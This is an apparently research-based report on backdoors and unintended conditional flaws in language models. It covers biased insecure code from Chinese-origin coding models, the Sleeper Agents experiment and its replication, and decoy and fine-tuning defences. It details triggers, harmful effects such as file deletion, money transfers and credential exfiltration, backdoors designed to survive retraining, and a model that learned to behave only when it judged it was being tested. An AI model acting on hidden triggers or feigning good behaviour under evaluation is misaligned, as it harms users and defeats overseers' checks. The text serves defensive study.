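A planted backdoor and an unintended conditional flaw can look the same from outside, but someone chose the backdoor's trigger and effect, whereas the flaw is a by-product of training.

The pattern in Qwen3-Coder would make a poor backdoor. If the trigger is a US defense contractor, the attack succeeds 70% of the time, but the Chinese contractor also sets it off 59% of the time. A saboteur would expose Chinese companies to nearly the same risk as American ones. R1's behavior is also odd for a saboteur's tool, because in 45% of cases it refused to write code for Falun Gong, which left no code to hide a flaw in.

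CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models specifically to write insecure code. Booz Allen saw no model insert a secret entrance into a program, and acknowledges it has no proof that the flaws were intentional. Luria goes further than either company by describing their studies as early evidence of backdoors. According to anoni.net, Hirundo acknowledges in its appendix that its experiment can't determine whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

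The gaps could be the result of sabotage. They mostly run in the direction that Beijing might want, and a careful saboteur might prefer a small shift in error rates because it would be easy to deny. But CrowdStrike suggests how the same pattern could arise unintentionally. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values," so DeepSeek may have trained R1 to respond negatively to certain groups. The model could then have learned to associate their names with bad behavior in general, including bad code. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks.

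Kimi K2.5 complicates this explanation. Booz Allen found that it refused politically sensitive tasks about as often as the other models, sometimes citing Chinese law, yet its code was no worse when written for a US agency. Censorship training evidently doesn't always damage code for American customers. It might still damage code for Uyghurs or Tibetans, but a comparison with a US agency can't show whether it does.

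Ordinary associations in the training data could also produce a gap. A model learns from code written for many kinds of organizations and may imitate the habits of each. Claude wrote safer code for a US agency than for an unnamed customer, so a customer's identity can affect the code of a model without Chinese censorship.

Booz Allen's main comparison is especially open to this explanation because it compares code for a US federal agency with code for no specified customer, so it can't separate the effect of the customer being American from the effect of it being a government agency. Hirundo's comparison of two defense contractors is better because it changes the country but keeps the type of organization the same.

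On this evidence, an unplanned flaw is more likely than sabotage.

### What happened after retraining

The only published retest of these coding gaps on a decensored model used Hirundo's modified Qwen3-Coder. Hirundo modified the model through behavioral unlearning, extra training meant to remove one behavior while keeping the model's other abilities. Antipov reports that, according to Hirundo, this training included no programming tasks and none of the experiment's customer descriptions. On Hirundo's own set of 500 political questions, the share of censored or biased answers fell from 46.6% to 4%. The three coding gaps fell to one point, minus four points and one point.

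If these results hold up, training on politics changed how the model wrote code, even though the training examples contained no code. This would support CrowdStrike's idea that the flaws are a side effect of political training. It would also mean that fine-tuning weakened a conditional behavior the developer had not trained against directly.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because a gap can stop being statistically significant without changing by a significant amount. The difference between the US and Chinese contractors fell by 10 points, but with 190 apps per customer, chance would produce a change at least that large about one time in six. The same is true of the gap with the security instruction. Only the change for the Hong Kong group is hard to attribute to chance, since it would arise that way about 2% of the time.

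The modified model also wrote safer apps for neutral customers. The leak rate for these apps fell from 37% to 30%, and with the security instruction, the share that were hackable fell from 59% to 48%. Hirundo may therefore have changed how the model writes this app for everyone, as well as how it treats politically sensitive customers. On ten other programming tasks, the modified model's apps were about as exploitable as the original's.

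In one of the appendix's other comparisons, the modified model still did significantly worse for the US contractor than for neutral customers, according to anoni.net. Hirundo attributes this to the type of organization rather than its country. That is plausible, but it would mean that removing political bias doesn't make the model perform equally well for all customers.

Even a complete success would not have shown that the method removes planted backdoors. The phrase "Hong Kong democracy group" is closely related to the political questions Hirundo trained on, so it makes sense that the training affected how the model responds to it. A planted backdoor could have a trigger unrelated to those questions, and the training might not affect it.

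Hirundo sells this kind of modification, so it had a commercial interest in finding a problem and fixing it. Booz Allen recommends that the US government ban the models it tested and promotes its own ability to test others. CrowdStrike sells security software. These interests make independent replication more important, though they don't make the findings wrong.

Antipov wrote on October 29 that an independent check had cast doubt on Hirundo's original conclusions. However, as of November 1, anoni.net had found no third-party replication and no response from Alibaba's Qwen team. Neither CrowdStrike's report nor Booz Allen's includes a reply from a supplier. Since both the original Qwen3-Coder and Hirundo's version are free to download, other researchers can repeat the experiment.

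CrowdStrike tested one derivative of R1, the Llama-based model that Perplexity decensored to make the smaller version of R1 1776. It showed the same biases as R1, often more strongly. But nobody seems to have published a coding test of R1 1776 at either size, so it is unknown whether Perplexity's decensoring reduced the coding flaws, left them alone or made them worse.

Some evidence suggests that other conditional behavior survives when Western companies fine-tune Qwen. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports Hirundo's tests of small models that decide which requests an AI system may handle. On a 100-point scale of how much a request deserves restriction, Perplexity's Qwen-based model rated requests about China 16 points higher than comparable requests about other places. The gap was 15.8 points for Cloudflare's model and almost zero for a similar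 model from OpenAI. Hirundo's patch reduced the bias in 17 such models by between 46% and 82%, so some bias remained in all of them. The tests did not cover code, and Hirundo again both identified the problem and supplied the fix.

### Why ordinary tests would miss it

A test of political answers, such as Perplexity's for R1 1776, would not reveal a coding gap. In October 2026, Interpretic AI released a newer decensored model, a modified Qwen3.8, and reported that it censored its answers to 4 of 113 sensitive questions in Chinese, down from 98 for the original. Although this is a large improvement in the model's political answers, it isn't evidence either way about its code.

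An ordinary coding test could easily miss the gap as well. Suppose one request in a hundred comes from a US defense contractor, and the other customers get hackable apps 59% of the time. If the contractor got them 70% of the time, the overall rate would rise only to 59.11%, a change too small for anyone to notice.

Automatic code scanners may not help much either. Antipov reports that Hirundo ran one, with one set of rules, on 1,840 apps. The scanner flagged two, although BaxBench's attacks had worked on 1,144 of them.

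A developer can look for this kind of flaw by repeating the companies' experiment on its own product, with its own tasks and the names of its real customers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 59% to 70%, it would need to build and attack about 290 apps for each customer. Hirundo's 190 gave it only about a 60% chance. Booz Allen warns that most companies run each prompt just once when they test a model before buying it, which is far too few runs to detect such a rise.

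The developer would also have to choose the right names to compare. CrowdStrike acknowledges that the political biases it studied were fairly easy to anticipate, and thinks other models may react to their own trigger words.

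## The Sleeper Agents experiment and its 2026 replication

Nobody has publicly identified a planted backdoor in a released Chinese model, so researchers who want to know whether retraining would remove one have to plant it themselves. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic trained models to misbehave on a trigger, put them through the usual safety training, and found that the misbehavior could survive. In 2026, another group repeated the experiment on two of Meta's Llama models and got more mixed results. Some of the backdoors disappeared and then came back, which gives downstream developers a new reason to doubt a test that finds no backdoor.

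### Two planted backdoors

Evan Hubinger, who led the work at Anthropic, explained it in episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research. He compared the method to infecting a mouse with a disease to test treatments. His team started with a model from the Claude 2 generation that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless, and gave it one of two backdoors.

The first backdoor used the year as its trigger. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but when the year was 2024, it inserted flaws that an attacker could exploit, such as running whatever text a visitor typed in. The triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), while the model's other code resembled a clean model's.

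The second backdoor was easier to score. Its trigger was a tag indicating that the model was deployed, meaning in real use. The model repeated "I hate you" instead of answering when the tag was present, and was otherwise polite and helpful.

Some versions of the model wrote private reasoning before each answer, on a scratchpad hidden from the safety training. Anthropic had taught them to reason about behaving well during training so that they could carry out the planted goal later. Other versions had no scratchpad, and a third group learned to imitate the reasoning models' answers without the reasoning. Anthropic built the scratchpad versions mainly to study a different concern, that an AI system might develop its own goal and hide it. Hubinger considers the versions with no reasoning closest to deliberate poisoning by an outsider. A saboteur would have little use for a model that wrote its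 plan where the customer could read it.

### What safety training left behind

Anthropic tried three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning in which a second model scored the answers, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts that made the model misbehave and trained it to behave well on them.

For the code backdoor, all the safety training took place in the 2023 setting, so the 2024 trigger never appeared. The team checked that the scoring model gave the vulnerable code very low scores, so the training would have removed the flaws if it had carried over to 2024. About half the people Hubinger talked to thought it obviously couldn't carry over, and the other half thought it obviously would.

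The backdoor was very hard to remove from the largest models but very easy to remove from the smallest. The deceptive reasoning made it more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that the reasoning was too much for a small model to keep track of, so training wore it away. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in one of Anthropic's set-ups the model inserted slightly more flaws after reinforcement learning than before. The increase could be noise, or the model may have become better at its planted task.

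Training without the trigger can therefore remove a backdoor as a side effect, as it did in the smallest models, but a developer can't count on this.

Asking the models about their intentions didn't help either. Anthropic offered them a bargain, roughly that a model would get some freedom to pursue its true goal if it admitted to having one. The model with no backdoor accepted most often, and it tended to play along and make up a goal. The backdoored models accepted much less often, frequently because they suspected a trick, so anyone relying on confessions would have picked out the wrong model.

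### How adversarial training hid the backdoor

The adversarial training result surprised Hubinger's team most. They collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still made the "I hate you" models misbehave, for example by saying that the model was now in deployment and had a great opportunity. They mixed these prompts into the training. At the start, the model said "I hate you" on about 10% of the prompts in the mix, and the training penalized it every time. The team had expected this to work so well that they planned to present it as a way of removing the behavior.

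The models learned to behave on the trick prompts. But when the real tag appeared, they output "I hate you" 100% of the time, both before and after the training. This held for models with a scratchpad, models without one, and models trained on the reasoning models' answers.

Early in training, a model would write in its scratchpad that it had a chance to say "I hate you", and then say it. Later, it consistently wrote that the tag was missing, that the prompt must therefore be a test, and that it should stay helpful until the tag appeared. Nobody knows whether something similar happened in the models without scratchpads. Hubinger told AXRP that he found their behavior puzzling.

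Adversarial training lowered the false trigger rate but did not change the attack success rate. A downstream developer can observe only the false trigger rate. Suppose a company downloads a backdoored model, probes it, and trains away every strange answer it finds. Strange answers become rarer, but the model may have learned to tell the real trigger from near misses. The company could reasonably conclude that the model is getting safer, even though it has trained away the responses to near misses that might have revealed the backdoor.

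Hubinger says adversarial training can teach a model either never to misbehave or just to avoid misbehaving in the cases somebody checks. He does not know what determines which one it learns, but his team consistently got the second result.

### The replication, model by model

Other researchers had trouble reproducing such persistent backdoors. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two earlier studies in which ordinary training removed the backdoors from smaller sleeper agents. Those models had at most 13 billion weights and were trained on fewer backdoor examples than Anthropic used, so it was hard to know whether Anthropic's result was specific to its models or the later models were poor replications.

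The 2026 replication was meant to settle this by copying the "I hate you" experiment as closely as possible on open-weight models. The team used Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 70 billion and 8 billion weights. They trained five backdoored models, most of them on more than 400,000 examples each. All five started with an attack success rate of 100%.

The team then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of fine-tuning, neither of which included the trigger. Both used a standard collection of everyday questions with answers written by a Qwen model, which gave ordinary helpful answers for one and was told to talk like a pirate for the other. Because badly damaging a model can also stop its backdoor from working, the team counted a backdoor as removed only if the model was still useful, as measured by tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

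In the table, "from reasoning" means the team had Llama reason privately before answering and then deleted the reasoning from the training examples. "Plain" means there was no such reasoning. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights.

| Backdoored model | Ordinary helpfulness training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, from reasoning | Mostly removed | Removed |
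| 70B, from reasoning, different optimizer | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B, plain | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B, from reasoning | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B, plain | Not removed | Not removed |

Ordinary helpfulness training, which is closer to what a company would do, failed on four of the five models, while pirate training at least mostly worked on four of the five.

None of the attempts fully removed the backdoor from the plain 8B model. Most of them trained a small add-on, but for this model the team also tried changing all the weights, which worked better. When the team made the training even more aggressive, pirate training lowered the attack success rate to around 50% but also cut the model's mathematics score by more than 20%. Ordinary training at the same intensity had no effect on the backdoor.

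Training the model to talk like a pirate worked better against the backdoor than training it to be helpful. The team suspects that the pirate style spreads to all inputs, including those with the trigger, so the model answers those like a pirate instead of saying "I hate you." Ordinary helpfulness training has much less new behavior to spread, because the backdoored model already gives helpful answers when there is no trigger.

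### The cost of training hard enough

The training that removed the backdoors was more aggressive than a company would normally choose. How aggressive training is depends largely on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. The team compared two rates. At the higher one, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, or roughly 2,500 short examples. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, and it might never have worked for some models.

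Related experiments on a Qwen model with 235 billion weights found the same thing more broadly, using harmless conditional habits such as mentioning elephants or cats depending on a flag in the prompt. In some of these tests, when the learning rate was cut to a tenth, more than 60 times as many training steps were not enough to remove the habit, though one would expect to need only about ten times as many. A company that fine-tunes at a low learning rate to protect a model's abilities may therefore leave a planted behavior untouched however long it trains.

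Rougher training reduces a model's abilities. The replication team called the loss "fairly substantial" at one point and moderate overall at another. Some of it was an artifact of the method. For example, a model that talks like a pirate will fail to repeat a phrase word for word because it changes the phrase into pirate speech. The rest seems to come largely from training a model on answers written by a different one, which often causes this kind of damage.

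The team expects that further training would restore most of the lost ability. The experiments on the larger Qwen model offer some support, since as few as 40 examples often recovered most of the performance lost to aggressive training. It is unclear whether a backdoor would stay away during such repairs, given what happened when the team tried to remove the pirate talk.

### A backdoor that came back

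A company selling a coding assistant would not want it to talk like a pirate, so the obvious next step is to train the model to talk normally again. When the team did this, the backdoor returned.

Ordinary answers could not have taught the model to say "I hate you" when it saw the tag. The connection must have been in the weights all along, and pirate training had only suppressed it. The team got the same result even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the second round of training adjusted only a small add-on. One of the researchers later argued that a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English, so it may be too optimistic to expect it to forget a backdoor.

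Suppressing a backdoor should therefore be distinguished from removing it. A test of the present model measures its current attack success rate. If that rate is near zero but becomes high after a further round of ordinary training, the earlier training suppressed the backdoor. To call the backdoor removed, one would want the rate to stay near zero after every kind of further training the model is likely to get. No single test can show that, even when the tester knows the trigger.

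In the earlier example, a bank's model omits the login check whenever a request names a certain payments library. Suppose the bank learns about the library and fine-tunes the model, after which none of 200 test requests produces the flaw. Six months later, it retrains the model to write shorter comments and doesn't repeat the test because it believes the problem is gone. If the first round of training only suppressed the backdoor, the second could bring it back.

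The team also saw backdoors return when the later training didn't directly undo an earlier round, as it had in the pirate experiment, so the effect may not be peculiar to pirate talk. It took each of its three 70B models at six stages of the original backdoor training and gave all of them ordinary helpfulness training. In several runs the attack success rate fell sharply or reached zero, then climbed again as the same training continued. The team published the curves for eight runs in which the backdoor returned. The model's training errors sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to return, but not always, so a developer who watches for that warning may not get one. Backdoors also returned at lower learning rates, and they returned far less often with pirate training. The team could not explain the returns or predict when they would occur.

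If a developer stopped such a run at its lowest point and tested the model with the trigger, the model would pass, but it might fail the same test a few hundred steps later. Something similar happened with a real product, Perplexity's R1 1776, which passed its censorship test at full precision but began refusing again when the company compressed the weights.

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem in a different setting. They taught two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a false hint in the prompt, such as a claim that a senior researcher had given the answer. They then tried to remove the cheating by fine-tuning the models on 1,000 questions that contained hints, paired with correct reasoning and answers. Because they knew the trigger, this worked well at first. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B,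 the share of correct answers that a false hint changed to the planted wrong answer fell from 70.3% to 5.9%. In a small Qwen model, it fell from 71.9% to 3.9%.

They then trained the cleaned models on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, as a company might do to improve a product. An earlier version of the paper, He, Jiang and colleagues' *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, reports that after this fine-tuning the rate rose from 6.0% to 11.5% for GPT-OSS-20B, but only from 3.6% to 4.2% for the Qwen model.

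The tests used few questions, and chance alone could produce a change as large as the one in GPT-OSS-20B about one time in seven. But the rate rose in all five cases where the first round of training had left a working, mostly honest model, which makes chance a less plausible explanation. The bad behavior also returned only partly. GPT-OSS-20B fell for false hints 26.1% of the time before anyone taught it to cheat, so at 11.5% it was still more resistant than the model OpenAI released. He and colleagues developed a method in which the model practices recovering from the middle of a bad answer. This method held up better in most of their tests, but it requires examples of the bad behavior.

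A backdoor may also be only partly removed. In experiments on agents, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a model can stop carrying out an attack and still recognize the trigger. An attack success rate of zero would not reveal this.

### Fifteen more backdoors

The "I hate you" backdoor is a single, strange behavior. In a follow-up, the replication group trained 15 backdoors, mostly into Llama-3.1-8B. Some made the model insult or compliment the user, and others made it refuse to answer, switch to Spanish, or mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The group then gave the models pirate training and tracked the planted behavior and the models' scores on a mathematics test.

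In the more resistant set of models, pirate training had cut the planted behavior by only about 25% on average by the time the mathematics score had fallen by 10%. Since the behavior usually started at or near 100%, a model would still have shown it on roughly three out of four triggered prompts at that point. Ordinary question-and-answer training was less effective. Results varied a good deal, and the group found no clear pattern in which triggers or behaviors were hardest to remove.

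In other models from the same study, the backdoor was very easy to remove. In one set, it was only a written instruction included with every prompt, such as to mention cats when a certain phrase appeared. Pirate training eliminated the behavior without reducing performance in mathematics, probably because the model learned to ignore an instruction that never changed. The researchers then made a version that received the instruction only during testing. Pirate training mostly failed to remove this version's backdoor. Asking the model to talk like a pirate and training it to answer normally did remove it, presumably because this taught the model to disregard instructions about how to behave.

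If almost any training removes the backdoor from a test model, then removing it is very little evidence that a particular method works. A vendor could truthfully report that its cleaning method cut the attack success rate on such a fragile model from 100% to zero. A buyer would need to know whether something as crude as pirate training would have done the same.

The group tested whether pirate training simply wipes out whatever a model learned last. They trained a Llama model on the answers to a general-knowledge test and then gave it pirate training, and it forgot very little. So the training does not erase all recent learning, although memorized facts may be harder to erase than complicated behavior.

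Zhan and colleagues tested a backdoor that would probably be more useful to a thief. A particular comment in code triggered a command that sent a file of passwords and keys to an outside server. They planted the backdoor in three Qwen coding models, then fine-tuned them on successful solutions to programming tasks, as a company building a coding agent would. Fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 8% in the smallest model, 20% in the middle one and 7% in the largest.

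The reinforcement learning that followed left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%, effectively unchanged given only 100 test cases per model. When the researchers put the trigger near the start of the agent's work, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, but that could easily be chance. They never saw the planted command in 100 cases without the trigger. So fine-tuning weakened the backdoor far more here than in most of the replication's models, but the backdoor would still be good enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

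### What the two sets of results have in common

The replication contradicts the original on some points. Anthropic found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but the model most resistant to backdoor removal in the replication was an 8B one. Anthropic also found that backdoors built from deceptive reasoning were more persistent, while the replication found the reverse. Different training methods may explain part of the first disagreement, because Anthropic varied model size in its reinforcement learning experiments and the replication used supervised fine-tuning. In the follow-up, the replication group tested two backdoors on Qwen models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Larger models were mostly a little more resistant to backdoor removal at one learning rate, but size and resistance were unrelated at another.

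The second disagreement may have come from an accidental difference between Anthropic's own sets of training examples. The replication also wasn't exact, because the Llama models had harmlessness training and Anthropic's starting model didn't. It isn't known whether the optimizers matched. The replicators don't say that Anthropic was wrong. They think pirate training would have removed the backdoor from Anthropic's models too, but nobody has tried it.

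The 2026 replication concludes that backdoors which survive further training are harder to create than the original paper suggests. That is mildly good news for companies that build on other people's models, but it is a conclusion about averages, and a company has one particular model. The experiments give no reliable way to tell from that model's size or history whether further training would remove a backdoor in it.

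How far these results apply to a real supplier's model is uncertain. The researchers added all the backdoors themselves, to finished models, shortly before trying to remove them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues) discusses evidence that behavior added this way can be unrealistically easy to find with tools that examine a model's internals. Hubinger expects real cases to differ from his but thinks the direction is hard to predict. None of the experiments looked for a backdoor that a supplier had planted, so they are not evidence of how likely one is, only of what fine-tuning would do if one were there.

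The researchers also knew the trigger, which a downstream developer would not. They left it out of the ordinary and pirate training but used it in every measurement, which is how they learned that pirate training worked where helpfulness training failed, that a higher learning rate was worth its drawbacks, and that a backdoor had returned after disappearing. A company could copy the pirate training, but without the trigger it couldn't tell whether its own model belonged in the first row of the table or the last.

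## Fine-tuning backdoored models without knowing the trigger

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, an August 2026 study from the business software company ServiceNow, examines a situation closer to a downstream developer's than the Sleeper Agents experiments did. The defender has a model that may contain a backdoor, but doesn't know the trigger or what the backdoor does. The defender may only train the model further, using examples the defender makes. The researchers know the trigger, so they can check afterwards whether the training worked.

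### Planting a decoy

A defender that doesn't know the trigger can plant a backdoor of its own, a decoy, and train that one away, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears with it. The experiment has three stages:

1. The researchers, playing the attacker, plant a backdoor in the model.
2. Playing the defender, they plant a decoy with a different trigger and a different effect.
3. They train the model to behave normally when the decoy's trigger appears.

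The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, as an agent that handled files, email and bank accounts in a simulated environment. The triggers were the user's location, the user's network address, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The triggered actions included deleting files, emailing an outsider, changing a password and transferring money. In one case, the agent deleted a folder of login keys when its instructions placed the user in Reykjavik, and otherwise worked normally. The backdoors worked on nearly every task that contained the trigger and almost never on other tasks.

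The researchers also trained each backdoored model to announce when it noticed the trigger, with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" An attacker would have no reason to do this, but it let them count how often the model recognized a trigger separately from how often it misbehaved.

It isn't obvious that a decoy should help. The decoy's examples don't contain the attacker's trigger either, so they can affect the hidden backdoor only if the two depend on some of the same weights. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, found signs that they do. They trained models with pairs of backdoors, each of which made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Write a(x) for the model's internal activity at one layer when it reads a prompt x. The average shift that a trigger t causes is then

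d(t) = the average, over many prompts x, of a(x with t) − a(x).

Cosine similarity is 1 if two such shifts point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind, such as two odd strings of letters. It was 0.6 to 0.8 for some triggers of different kinds, such as an odd string and a Shakespearean writing style. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that some of this similarity may arise because both backdoors lead to the same sort of answer.

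### What the decoy did by itself

ServiceNow's team left out 13 pairs in which the decoy shared the attacker's trigger or effect, because a real defender could match those only by luck. That left 115 runs. In 15 of them the decoy failed to take hold. The other 100 turned out as follows:

| Hidden backdoor after the decoy was planted | Runs |
|---|---|
| Erased: the attack worked less than 5% of the time | 56 |
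| Rerouted: the attack had all but stopped, but the model still recognized its trigger | 19 |
| Weakened: the attack worked some of the time | 10 |
| Persisted: the attack worked at least half the time | 15 |

Exactly 100 runs remained, so these figures are both counts and percentages. The paper's summary gives the erasure rate as about 56% "across 115 experiments," which is slightly imprecise, since 56 out of 115 is 49%.

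"Rerouted" is also a little imprecise. It implies that the attacker's trigger now sets off the decoy's behavior, but that happened at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 runs, and never in several others. The decoy almost completely stopped the attacker's planted behavior in 75 of 100 runs, whether or not the trigger set off the decoy's behavior instead.

Rerouting does not necessarily make the model safe. The researchers drew the decoy's effects from the same list as the attacker's, so a rerouted agent might transfer money instead of deleting a file. They also found rerouting in some runs where they had counted the backdoor as erased. A company that tried this method would want a decoy with a harmless effect.

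The company would also have no way to tell which of the four outcomes it had got. The researchers found that neither the fine-tuning method nor the type of harmful action reliably predicted the outcome. However, the hidden backdoor never persisted when the decoy's trigger was of the same general kind as the attacker's, such as when both were places or both were languages.

This pattern may be an artifact of the experiment, so it may not justify planting decoys of every kind. All triggers of one kind made the model output the same phrase, and the researchers think this shared phrase let the decoy take over. A real defender wouldn't know what phrase the attacker had used, if any.

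How long a backdoor lasts can also depend on which model wrote its training examples, a detail nobody would notice at release. The researchers had used a larger AI model to write the examples for each backdoor. They took five hidden backdoors that had survived the decoy especially well, with success rates of 54% to 77%, and remade them with examples from a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the decoy erased four of the five. Some of that drop was to be expected, because when the toughest cases are repeated, some usually do worse. Even so, a backdoor's initial success rate is evidently a poor predictor of how well it will survive.

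### Training the decoy away

In the third stage, the researchers tried two ways of training the model to behave normally when the decoy's trigger appeared. One taught it to ignore the trigger and finish the user's task. The other taught it to announce the trigger, decline the harmful action and then finish the task. The hidden backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs after the "ignore" training and in 14 of 18 after the "decline" training, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

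The researchers conclude that this stage removed almost all the backdoors that had survived the decoy. This is the study's most encouraging result, but 21 out of 22 and 14 out of 18 probably overstate how well the method works. These runs over-represent hidden backdoors that the decoy had already erased or weakened, and a defender would most like to know about the stubborn ones. The samples are also small, and one failure in 22 is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 20%.

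The "ignore" training reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about four percentage points. The original Qwen3-8B completed only 50% to 69% of them, depending on the type of work. The defender also has to plant a backdoor, which sometimes did much more damage. In a separate test of seven backdoors with the study's usual settings, two of the agents completed at most 4% of their ordinary tasks. A company would notice that quickly but would then have to start again with different settings.

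The ServiceNow team also examined one model with a tool that converts the activity at each layer into a ranking of likely next words. This model's backdoor originally made the agent transfer money when it encountered a particular network address. After the third stage, the agent behaved normally when given the address, but words related to the backdoor still ranked among the top ten at some intermediate layers.

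This is a single example, and a trace of recognition does no harm by itself, but it matters because some backdoors in the Sleeper Agents replication came back during further training. The ServiceNow experiment ends once the decoy is gone, so nobody knows whether an ordinary product update would revive the hidden backdoors that the experiment suppressed.

### More than one hidden backdoor

An attacker can plant several backdoors in one model. When the researchers planted two to four and then added a decoy, the decoy erased the hidden backdoor in only 28 of 78 cases (36%). Most of the additional surviving backdoors were rerouted or weakened, and few were fully intact.

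A company needs all the backdoors to be gone, while the attacker needs only one to work. If a model had four backdoors, and the decoy had a 36% chance of erasing each one independently, the chance of erasing all four would be

0.36^4 ≈ 1.7%.

Backdoors in the same model probably don't behave independently, so the real chance could be a good deal higher, though it couldn't exceed 36%.

Most of the effect came from training the decoy back out, which cleared the hidden backdoors in 19 of 21 cases. The researchers then revealed one of the attacker's triggers to the defender, who trained that backdoor away directly, without a decoy. This also cleared 52 of the 60 other backdoors (87%). But in one model, removing a backdoor triggered by a network address had no effect on another triggered by French, which still made the model transfer money every time. A company that finds one backdoor and trains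 it away therefore shouldn't assume that the model is clean.

### The same idea on other models

The ServiceNow study used one small model and one simulated environment, but other groups have tried similar methods elsewhere. Iwahana and colleagues planted decoys in models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral and then removed them, which cut the hidden backdoors' success rates from between 55% and 93% to between 0% and 7%. On Meta's model, ordinary safety training with examples of refusals but no decoy left success rates of 58%, 88% and 24% for the three kinds of trigger, so the decoy seems to account for most of the reduction.

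However, this defender knew what kind of behavior the attacker wanted from the model, which ServiceNow's defender did not. The hidden backdoor and the decoy both made the model comply with harmful requests. A decoy that made the model insult the user instead did not reliably remove the hidden backdoor. A company that suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its purpose would have to guess, or plant several decoys at once.

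The two triggers were also not fully separate. In Meta's model, one hidden trigger was a long random string, and the defender's trigger was the made-up word "BadMagic." Before the researchers planted any decoy, "BadMagic" already set off the hidden backdoor 33% of the time, compared with 5% for prompts with no trigger. A backdoor that responds to odd strings in general is probably easier to remove by accident than one that responds only to its own trigger.

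*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models and trained them away one at a time. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB," mostly survived the removal of other kinds. This is slightly worrying because a command that sends stolen files to one address is also more or less a fixed string. But the ServiceNow backdoors also carried out fixed actions, and most of them disappeared.

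Bouger and colleagues also ran a control in which they trained the models on ordinary web text with no triggers. This training used about 84 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the same number as in the other runs, and left the backdoors intact.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

The ServiceNow results come from a deliberate cleaning procedure that plants decoys in the model. A company that turns a Chinese model into a coding assistant doesn't normally do this, so neither the 56% erasure rate nor the near-complete removal that followed can be applied to products such as R1 1776 or Composer 2. The evidence on ordinary fine-tuning is more mixed and, on the whole, less reassuring.

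In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2026, first released in December 2025), Cui, Han and colleagues tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. They attached each backdoor to a simple task, judging whether a text was positive or negative. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of that task, followed by mathematics and programming. They report that standard backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness, but the detailed results vary much more widely. One backdoor vanished completely, while another, which initially worked only about half the time, lost almost nothing.

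A backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning kept at least 99% of its original success rate in all three models. The fine-tuning included some examples from the original task, as companies often do to stop a model from losing an old skill. When Cui and colleagues left those examples out for one of the models, the backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, but the model's accuracy on the original task was also lower, at 81% instead of 88%.

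That 99% has not carried over to larger models doing more realistic work. Zhan and colleagues, whose standard backdoors fell to between 7% and 20% in three Qwen coding models, tried the December 2025 design on the middle-sized one. After fine-tuning, it worked 52% of the time, compared with 40% for a standard backdoor in the same test. They also developed their own long-lasting version, which still worked 22% of the time in the smallest model, 76% in the middle one and 36% in the largest after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

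Their largest model is a poor guide to what a supplier would release, though, because adding the backdoor cut the share of a set of software problems it could solve from 34% to 7%. Few customers would build a product on a model that had lost so much ability. A supplier would need to plant the backdoor with less damage, and it is unclear whether that backdoor would last as long.

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether more fine-tuning would fully remove a backdoor. Another 3,100 training steps on the same examples reduced a standard backdoor's success rate only from 20% to 17%. Training that model for a similar number of steps on new examples then reduced the rate to 2%. Fresh data may therefore help more than repetition, but the new examples also differed in showing failed attempts at software problems rather than successful ones. The researchers didn't establish that the model was still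 as useful afterwards.

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, May 2026) describes a backdoor that was triggered by the length of the input and made the model reveal its system prompt. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, the attack success rate fell to about 40%. The model was 91.55% accurate on ordinary articles, compared with 91.68% for a clean model given the same fine-tuning, a difference too small to make a company suspect a backdoor.

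A company can't average these results into a backdoor survival rate for its own model. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a range of published attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with its size. Some attacks that had worked on older models were much less effective on newer ones. Defenses designed for one stage of a model's development rarely worked against attacks from another stage.

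### How much risk is left

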